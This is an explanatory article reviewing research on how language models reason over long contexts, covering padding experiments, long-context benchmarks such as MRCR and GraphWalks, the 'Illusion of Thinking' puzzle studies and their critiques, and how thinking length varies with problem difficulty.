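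Du and colleagues found that removing the essays restored most of the lost accuracy. They had Mistral recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only the recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of padding, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. It also raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent without padding, so a small part of the gain probably comes from restating the problem. For GPT-4o, the gain was at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks with real documents. Because a fresh context removes both the length and the content of the essays, we can't tell from this experiment which of them reduced accuracy.

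To settle the question, researchers would need to give a model a calculation, surround the facts it needs with 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and measure its attention to each fact as it works. Neither study did this. Liu's lookup results also come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and only Qwen2.5 1.5B read neutral text as long as 32,000 tokens.

### A reasoning record is full of similar items

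A long record of a model's own reasoning may resemble the five near-copies more than the 32,000 neutral tokens, though neither study tested models on their own reasoning. Lines such as "3 + 5 = 8" and "8 × 2 = 16" have the same form and share numbers, so they probably produce more similar keys than unrelated prose would.

Many of these similar lines should be harmless. If several of them repeat that the team has 8 members, the model gets the same information by attending to any of them, and the repetition may even help. Lines about other quantities may also do little damage, if they behave like Liu's statements about other nouns. The risk comes from lines that give the same quantity a different value. A model writes such lines when it abandons a guess, corrects a slip or updates a running total, and a longer record tends to contain more of them. Accuracy would then fall as the context grew,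 even if length itself did no harm.

The MD5 experiment suggests that this explanation has limits, because gpt-oss kept track of the calculation even though its record contained many outdated values of the same quantities. A model can evidently learn to pick the latest value in some settings, perhaps by restating or labelling it clearly. A proof that adds facts without revising old ones should also suffer less from competition than a search that tries and rejects many values for the same unknown.

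### Where the best models stand

Developers often test long contexts with MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). The survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) describes the hardest common version. A long text contains eight requests in the same format, each with its own response, and the model has to reproduce one of the responses, such as the fifth. The eight are near-copies of one another, but their order determines the right answer, so MRCR measures competition without the ambiguity in Liu's task.

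Scores on this test have risen quickly. The survey lists OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists results for two later models.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

Not every model that accepts a million tokens does this well. Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model older than Gemini 4, lists 77.3 per cent at 128,000 tokens and 26.6 per cent at a million. But GPT-6 Astra's score shows that a transformer can find the right item in a long context full of similar ones.

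GraphWalks, a test introduced by OpenAI, helps separate lookup from reasoning. The context describes a network of points joined by arrows, with random strings as names. In the Parents task, the model lists every point with an arrow leading to a given point. In the breadth-first search task, it follows the arrows from a starting point and lists every point exactly a given number of steps away. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published these scores in June 2026. They combine the share of listed points that are correct with the share of correct points that the model listed.

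| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

When the context grew from 256,000 to a million tokens, Mythos 5 lost 2.5 points on lookup and almost 12 on search. We would expect this if using facts in a long context is harder than finding them. But the other two models lost about as much on lookup as on search, so the gap is clear only in Mythos 5, which had nearly mastered lookup.

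Occasional lookup errors could also add up over a search. If each lookup succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, nine in a row would succeed about 80 per cent of the time, close to Mythos 5's search score at a million tokens. At 256,000 tokens, its lookups were almost perfect, but it still lost 9 points on search. Repeated lookup errors would explain that loss only if each search took hundreds of lookups. Anthropic gives no score for short contexts, so some of the loss may come from the search being hard at any length. GraphWalks also pads its contexts with more of the same network, so longer contexts contain more competing items as well as more tokens.

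Anthropic has since changed how it reports long-context ability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, both list ProgramBench as their only long-context test. The benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its November model, includes neither MRCR nor GraphWalks.

In ProgramBench, a model receives a finished program and its documentation, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1's versions passed 87.6 per cent of the hidden tests, in sessions that ran up to a million tokens. Much of the context in such a session is the model's own earlier commands and their results, so it resembles a reasoning record more closely than a supplied document does. Models can therefore do useful work with a very long record, but measuring how much the length reduces accuracy would require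 comparing long and short records on the same task.

Models still struggle to combine everything relevant in a long document. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, an independent benchmark, tests models on questions about long, fragmented medical records. In November 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, gave an answer that was complete and didn't contradict the record only 43.9 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Sol scored highest for avoiding contradictions, at 98.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest for completeness, at 64.8 per cent. Most failures were therefore omissions. The models may have missed the facts, or found them and judged them unimportant.

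## What did "The Illusion of Thinking" find, and how much of it has held up?

"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. As puzzles got bigger, these models went from solving them reliably to almost never solving them, and their chains of thought began to get shorter near the size where they failed. Later tests found similar drops in newer models, mostly on larger problems. A given model in a given test format does seem to fail above a certain problem size, but the evidence for a general limit on reasoning is much weaker.

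These puzzles take only a few hundred tokens to state, so most of the context is the model's own working. They therefore resemble a growing reasoning record more closely than padded prompts do. But bigger puzzles are also harder in other ways, and the original experiment didn't separate the effect of longer context from the effect of that added difficulty.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted problems they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules. Standard mathematics tests don't allow this, and their answers may be in the models' training data.

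The best known of their four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It starts with n disks of different sizes stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move until the other n − 1 disks are on the middle peg. The player then moves the largest disk and brings the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

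M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes a minimum of M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1 moves. One disk takes 1 move, 3 take 7, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although the method stays the same.

The table shows all four puzzles and roughly where the models of early 2025 failed.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at which models failed |
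|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to the third peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
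| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a target stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model trained on R1's output. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models couldn't run code. A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

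### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero, so longer reasoning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

Claude's reasoning traces changed in a similar way. With one to four disks, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven, its later attempts were slightly more accurate than its earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none of its attempts were correct anywhere in the trace.

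The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then began to fall near the size where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below their token limits. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far reasoning can scale, but a model could also write less for other reasons.

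The growing list of moves doesn't explain the collapse well. With 10 disks, Claude sometimes made more than 100 moves before its first mistake, but with 12 it failed before the 50th. If the length of the list were the main cause, the first mistake should come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. The size of the puzzle must have mattered in some other way, such as by changing the reasoning that came before the list.

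### Did the models run out of room?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment's design caused the failures. One objection was that the larger puzzles need very long answers. Lawsen estimated about 10 tokens per move, which gives these lengths for the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
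| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 disks from the later version of their paper.

But the models failed at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the output limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the lists contained mistakes long before they ended. The first mistake typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves with eight disks, and after about 100 of the 1,023 with ten. A model that was only abbreviating would have left a correct but unfinished list. Output limits therefore explain the failures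 on the largest puzzles, but not why the collapse began at eight or nine disks.

Other critics blamed the randomness in how models pick tokens, since a long answer gives more chances for an unlucky choice. Shojaee and colleagues had R1 always pick the most likely token, and its accuracy still collapsed. On eight disks it scored zero, compared with 18.2 per cent with random sampling. This rules out unlucky choices as the main cause, though a small error rate on each move could still add up over hundreds of moves.

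*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then starting a new request from the position it had reached. In ten attempts at each size from 3 to 10 disks, Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks up. It also used fewer tokens per request at those sizes. Answer length can't explain that drop, because each request asked for the same small number of moves.

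They also tried having two copies of Gemini take turns, with a shared memory of the moves so far. This did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. The copies often made legal moves in circles without getting closer to the goal. The growing shared memory may have contributed. But the copies also had to work out the current position from each other's moves, while the single model received it in its prompt.

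### Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution

The original experiment used a boat for three people in the larger River Crossing puzzles. Lawsen pointed out that at most five pairs can cross in such a boat, so models scored zero on puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution. A boat for two can take at most three pairs across, while a boat for four can take any number.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases from the later version of the paper. They argue that this doesn't affect their conclusion, because models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude made its first mistake as early as the fourth.

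That reply holds for the models they tested, but it doesn't seem to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can ferry all the others by taking a second pair across, rowing back and repeating. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent, so the model only has to keep count. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat that held three people, so few sequences of crossings worked. Success therefore depended more on how tightly the rules restricted each move than on the number of pairs or the length of the solution.

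### Carrying out a method and finding one

Lawsen's third objection was that a long list of moves tests whether a model can carry out a method, not whether it can find one. Lawsen asked several models to write a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence of reasoning. They wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself. A model that writes a correct program can state a general method for the puzzle, but the mistakes in its list show that it can't yet apply that method hundreds of times without error.

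Shojaee and colleagues had tested this directly by putting an algorithm in the prompt. The models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and their performance collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, so they concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm was the recursive method described above. A model that already knew it would gain nothing from reading it again, so the lack of improvement fits a failure to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues added Checker Jumping because its solution is less familiar, but the algorithm they supplied was a search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it still has to find the right moves, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about how well models follow steps.

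Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for both puzzles, again without tools. To see where mistakes happened, they ran each move in a separate request that showed only the strategy and the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on any move. These low, evenly spread error rates also help explain how another team completed a million-step solution by running each move separately and taking a vote.

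In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the errors were concentrated in a few moves. These went wrong more than half the time for o4-mini with 12 or more checkers of each colour and for GPT-5.2 with 15, while most moves had almost no errors. Voting couldn't fix the hard moves because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The hard moves also mostly differed between the models, so they can't simply be the hardest positions in the puzzle.

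In these tests, the models already had the strategy and saw no record of earlier moves, so their errors came from applying a known rule to particular positions, not from poor planning or a growing context. Pushkin and Abbé reduced these errors by having the model predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions and taking a vote among the overlapping predictions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent of runs. The models of early 2025 had failed on the version that takes 24 moves, though they had neither the strategy nor the voting.

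### Nine puzzles and newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, each at five or more levels of difficulty. All the models did well on most puzzles at the first level, and average success dropped most sharply between the third and fourth.

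The newer models generally got to higher levels. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of all the problems and Gemini 3 Pro over 70 per cent. GPT-5 Pro usually reached the fifth or sixth level, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the original experiment, often failed between the first and third on the harder kinds of puzzle.

But the models ranked differently from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro was the strongest on Boolean satisfiability, which requires setting each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. It solved these problems at every level up to the sixth, yet failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. DeepSeek was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. A single limit on reasoning wouldn't produce such an uneven pattern, so training and test format probably matter as well.

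The test also made some failures more likely. Utsho and colleagues designed the fifth level to be too hard for most such models, and they didn't raise the token limit for harder problems. They counted an answer as a collapse if it was incomplete or their program couldn't read it, so a collapse in their results isn't always a failure of reasoning. Four of the six models failed Sudoku even at the easiest level, perhaps partly because of the format, a string of 81 digits without rows or columns.

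### Long chains of deduction

A more recent test covers models released up to April 2026 and comes closer to separating difficulty from length. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) built a benchmark called ProloNg from small programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each program consists of facts and rules, such as "p(X, Y) is true if q ..." The model has to decide whether a given statement follows from the program.

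Each problem asks whether a statement can be proved from a set of facts and rules. The solver works backwards from the statement through the rules until it reaches facts. A problem's depth is the number of rules along the longest such path. There are 200 problems at each even depth from 0 to 22. Half the statements can be proved, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest problems in about half a second.

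All eight models were close to perfect on shallow problems, and most were near chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as the best model until depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and still scored 67 per cent at depth 20. An earlier abstract of the work, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, reported that every model eventually fell to chance.

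The models' mistakes were mostly to call provable statements unprovable, and most models answered "unprovable" more often as problems got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave that answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements. This bias also makes some correct answers look better reasoned than they were. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable statements at that depth, but it identified the missing fact in its reasoning summary in only 34 cases.

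Lawsen's objection about output limits also applies to the deepest problems. Depth counts only the longest path through a proof, and because the rules branch, a proof at depth 22 has to establish about 5,600 statements. Most models were limited to 64,000 tokens of output, or about 11 per statement, which is too few to write out the proof. Failure at depth 22 is therefore weak evidence of a limit on deduction. A proof at depth 10 has about 230 statements, which leaves about 280 tokens for each. Four open models still averaged only about 70 per cent at that depth, although two of them, both versions of Qwen3.5, often ran out of tokens before answering.

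In the main test, deeper problems come with longer programs. To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues then took programs of about 2,600 tokens and asked both deep and shallow questions about each. The table shows the average accuracy of four open models.

| Depth | Tokens in the original program | Accuracy, original program | Accuracy, program of 2,604 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
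| 0 | 133 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether a fact is in the program, but lengthening the program from 133 to 2,604 tokens still lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. With the length held constant, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered accuracy by 17 points. A model that fails on a large problem may therefore be failing because the program is long or because the question is deep.

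It's less clear that the number of tokens causes the loss of accuracy on longer programs. The extra text in ProloNg consists of rules and facts in the same form as the ones the model needs, and text that competes with the needed information did far more harm than neutral text in Liu's lookup test. A longer program may also lead a model to write more before answering, so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers it never finished.

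### What survives

The original thresholds are now mainly of historical interest. A narrower finding has held up in the replication with Gemini, the nine-puzzle test and ProloNg: accuracy on one kind of problem, in one format, can fall steeply over a small range of sizes. The fall in thinking tokens also has some support. In ProloNg, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 wrote most at intermediate depths and less on the deepest problems. But the two Qwen3.5 models kept writing more as depth increased, and output from the other models rose only modestly.

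Later results count against a much broader conclusion that some commentators drew in 2025, that even reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they saw in training. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* presented the paper's results as evidence for this view. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98 per cent on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent. Mathematicians had also shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that number to 186. Nobody had proved this before, so the model couldn't have copied it from its training data.

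These successes don't show that Astra could write out the 4,095 moves for 12 disks without a mistake. A hard proof may depend on a few good ideas, and the model can go back and correct a wrong step before answering. Listing the moves takes no new ideas, but every move in the answer has to be right. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the four original puzzles on Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the puzzle sizes at which they start to fail are unknown.

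Any threshold would also depend on how researchers ran the test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model copes with unfamiliar interactive environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent, at lower cost, when the system preserved its reasoning between requests and used compaction in long conversations. Much of the shortfall in the first score came from how the test handled the record of Astra's earlier reasoning, though that score alone could have been mistaken for a limit on the model's ability to reason.

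## Do models think longer when a problem is harder?

Models usually think longer when a problem is harder, but length tracks difficulty only roughly. Averaged over many models, the number of thinking tokens rises with difficulty. However, a model may write less near the limit of what it can solve, as several did in "The Illusion of Thinking". Models also tend to write less about the same problem when unrelated text comes before it, so a long context can lower accuracy by shortening the reasoning.

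### Amount, allocation and value

How much a model thinks, how well it matches its thinking to difficulty, and how much each extra token helps are three separate things. A model that writes 20,000 tokens on every problem thinks a lot but does not adjust to difficulty. If its answers are settled after 5,000 tokens, the remaining 15,000 help little.

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that thinking should grow in proportion to a problem's complexity. Since complexity is hard to measure, it suggests two simpler tests. A more complex question should never get fewer tokens than a simpler one, and two unrelated questions asked together should get about as many tokens as they would in total if asked separately.

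On average, models use more tokens on harder questions. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, token use grows roughly exponentially with difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both reasoning and non-reasoning models write longer answers to harder problems.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) compared two gpt-oss models with people on six kinds of short problem. Within each kind, problems that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. The effort setting hardly affected these correlations or, on arithmetic, the number of tokens. Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns in training how to divide its effort, and that the setting only caps the total. But a cap seldom matters on short problems, so this may not hold for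 longer ones.

Models can use more tokens on harder problems and still fail more often. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), average token use was roughly 4,000 to 11,000 on the easiest puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 5.7 per cent. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens on the items it failed as on those it passed.

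### The same problem in a longer context

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models the same problems in four contexts: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, after an earlier turn of conversation about another problem, and beside a second problem in the same message. The table shows accuracy on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with the average number of thinking tokens per problem in brackets.

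| Model | Alone | After irrelevant text | After an earlier turn | Beside a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 (28,771) | 67.8 (16,415) | 67.0 (17,404) | 62.4 (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 (9,240) | 67.0 (6,252) | 71.0 (7,530) | 52.8 (5,635) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 (24,180) | 64.0 (11,876) | 69.3 (19,831) | 64.0 (17,408) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 (23,090) | 80.3 (19,879) | 82.5 (21,693) | 67.0 (13,653) |
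| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 (29,615) | 70.8 (23,380) | 72.8 (30,421) | 65.0 (19,630) |

The models could use up to 80,000 thinking tokens, so they almost never reached the limit. When a problem followed an earlier turn, only Kimi wrote slightly more than it did when given the problem alone. When two questions were asked together, all five models spent 28 to 41 per cent fewer tokens on each than when it was asked alone.

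After irrelevant text, the models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. gpt-oss wrote 51 per cent less and lost 9.8 points, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote 14 per cent less and lost 2.5. The other three models fell between these two, in the same order on both measures. But much shorter reasoning doesn't always come with a large loss of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini wrote 74 per cent less after an earlier turn and lost less than a point.

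When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the mathematics problems 50 times each, adding irrelevant text mainly hurt accuracy on the medium and hard ones. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs gave almost the same results. On easier problems, adding a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5's reasoning by 18 per cent, and longer additions cut it by half.

### Why the models stop sooner

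Most of the missing text would have come after the model had found an answer, so the model mainly did less checking. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-32B normally reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens and then wrote another 2,624. With the irrelevant text, it reached a candidate after 698 tokens, 12 per cent fewer, and then wrote another 1,677, 36 per cent fewer.

The shorter traces might have ended sooner because their reasoning looked more complete. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished traces from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, and only the text added before the problem changed. The model ended its reasoning in 21 per cent of continuations with no added text, 26 per cent with 128 added tokens, and 46 per cent with 16,000. The share of continuations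 containing "but" fell from 46 per cent with no added text to 20 per cent with 16,000 added tokens.

This shows that the context itself can make a model stop, whatever its reasoning contains, but not whether the cause is the length of the context or the unusual form of the prompt. The result varies between models. Gemma 4 finished 16.1 per cent of its traces with or without the irrelevant text, although an earlier turn of conversation raised that to 32.9 per cent. Its reasoning was still much shorter after irrelevant text, so something other than a greater tendency to stop near the end must have shortened it.

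Confidence may be part of the explanation. When asked to rate its partial solutions, Qwen3-32B gave the highest rating to 41.2 per cent of one set of traces with no added text, and to 85.4 per cent of the same traces after 16,000 irrelevant tokens.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether more checking would restore the accuracy by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to traces written after the irrelevant text. With that text still in place, Qwen3.5's accuracy rose from 67.8 to 68.5 per cent and Gemma's from 67.0 to 68.3. When they removed the text before the check, accuracy reached 69.3 and 71.8 per cent respectively. The check therefore worked better without the irrelevant text, but Qwen3.5 remained well below the 74.5 per cent it scored on the problems alone, which suggests that reduced checking was not the whole problem.

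They also trained Olmo 3 7B on examples with irrelevant material in the context. After 32,000 irrelevant tokens, the retrained model wrote 2,806 thinking tokens per problem, almost as many as the 2,869 it wrote without them. Its accuracy with the irrelevant tokens rose from 91.4 per cent before retraining to 93.8 per cent, still below the 96.1 per cent it scored without them. Shorter reasoning therefore can't explain the whole loss. It may explain some of the harm in Du and colleagues' padded problems, but these results suggest that a long context also makes the reasoning itself less effective.

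### Do better models put their thinking in the right places?

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, tested models on 125 interactive visual puzzles, such as dragging a sofa around an on-screen corner. To see whether models used more tokens on harder tasks, they divided the tokens a model used on the hardest quarter of the tasks by those it used on the easiest quarter.

| Model | Tasks solved | Thinking on hardest quarter, relative to easiest |
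|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 2.3 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 1.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.5% | 2.0 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.1% | at most 1.07 times |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.7% | at most 1.07 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | at most 1.07 times |

Across ten models, success had a correlation of 0.82 with this ratio and −0.75 with the logarithm of the total amount of thinking. GPT-6 Astra used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32 per cent of the tasks. Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger models succeed by thinking at the right points rather than by thinking more.

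The correlation fits that conclusion, but a model may also allocate its thinking well because it is more capable. A model that misreads the screen may not tell an easy puzzle from a hard one, while a capable model finishes the easy ones quickly. Thinking more also helped some models a great deal. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest took Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 29.6 to 74.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra from 67.2 to 83.2, though Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. The amount of thinking can therefore affect how well a given model does, even though it is a poor way to compare different models.

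Other evidence suggests that extra thinking can hurt performance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Its hardest benchmark, HiToM, includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third believes. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent on it at the lowest effort setting and 69.3 at the highest. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1 per cent when it reasoned freely, but 70.6 when the researchers cut off its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Effort made little difference on the simpler benchmarks.

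Some of this harm may come from the limit Gong and colleagues set on output, which was generally 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. The wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1, another model they tested, were concentrated in that same range. In many of its long failures, the model may have run out of tokens before giving an answer. If so, a cap on thinking would help by leaving room for one. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show whether long reasoning is harmful in itself.

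### When extra tokens stop helping

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, found that models were most accurate at an intermediate reasoning length. They tested models on tasks that involve following a simple machine as it moves between a fixed set of states. The most accurate length tended to be longer for tasks that required more moves, but not for tasks with more possible states. A harder problem therefore does not necessarily call for more tokens.

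Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured how much of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking comes after it has settled on an answer. Lorup interrupted the model every 2,048 tokens, made it answer, and counted it as settled from the point where every forced answer matched the final one. On a set of hard problems, 54 per cent of the thinking came after that point, and on a broader set, 64 per cent did.

Using this to save tokens is difficult because the model's answer may still change later. Stopping after three matching answers in a row lowered accuracy by as much as 9.2 points. Lorup had more success training the model on its own shortest correct solutions. The resulting model used a third fewer tokens, with accuracy within one point of the original when both had a limit of 32,000 tokens. Late tokens usually add little, but a few hard problems depend on them. When the limit was 80,000, the trained model solved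 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the original, mostly in competition mathematics.

Extra tokens don't always help most on the hardest problems, since a model may fail them however long it thinks. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) warns that the problems with lower accuracy may not be the ones where longer reasoning improves the answers. In its experiments, when small Qwen3 models were rewarded for length, the later increases in length came with more repetition.

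### Why might effort fall near a collapse?

Effort also falls in some newer models. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, tested models on HorizonMath, a set of mostly unsolved mathematical problems. Level 0 problems have already been solved, and the researchers judged that level 3 problems need a major breakthrough. The table shows average output on failed attempts, in thousands of tokens.

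| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

The three open models in the table, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, also changed approach more often per thousand tokens on harder problems. Wang, Motwani and colleagues suggest that models give up on each approach sooner. But Kimi, which changed approach most often, still wrote more at level 3 than at level 0, so giving up on approaches sooner doesn't necessarily mean thinking less overall.

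A model may have learned how much to write for familiar kinds of problems. If so, its reasoning length should depend on how closely a problem resembles the training data, and different training should change that length. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length could follow complexity on mazes similar to the training examples, but the relationship disappeared on less similar ones, which supports the first prediction. The retraining of Olmo supports the second prediction. A model may even set its reasoning length before it starts reasoning. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the model's internal activity while reading the question predicted the number of thinking tokens, and that altering this activity changed the number.

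However, an internal sign of difficulty doesn't necessarily control how long a model reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found a direction in a model's hidden states that tracked difficulty, but pushing the states along it changed reasoning length by no more than 5 per cent. These experiments make learned habits a plausible cause of the fall in reasoning length near a collapse, but they don't show that habits cause it.

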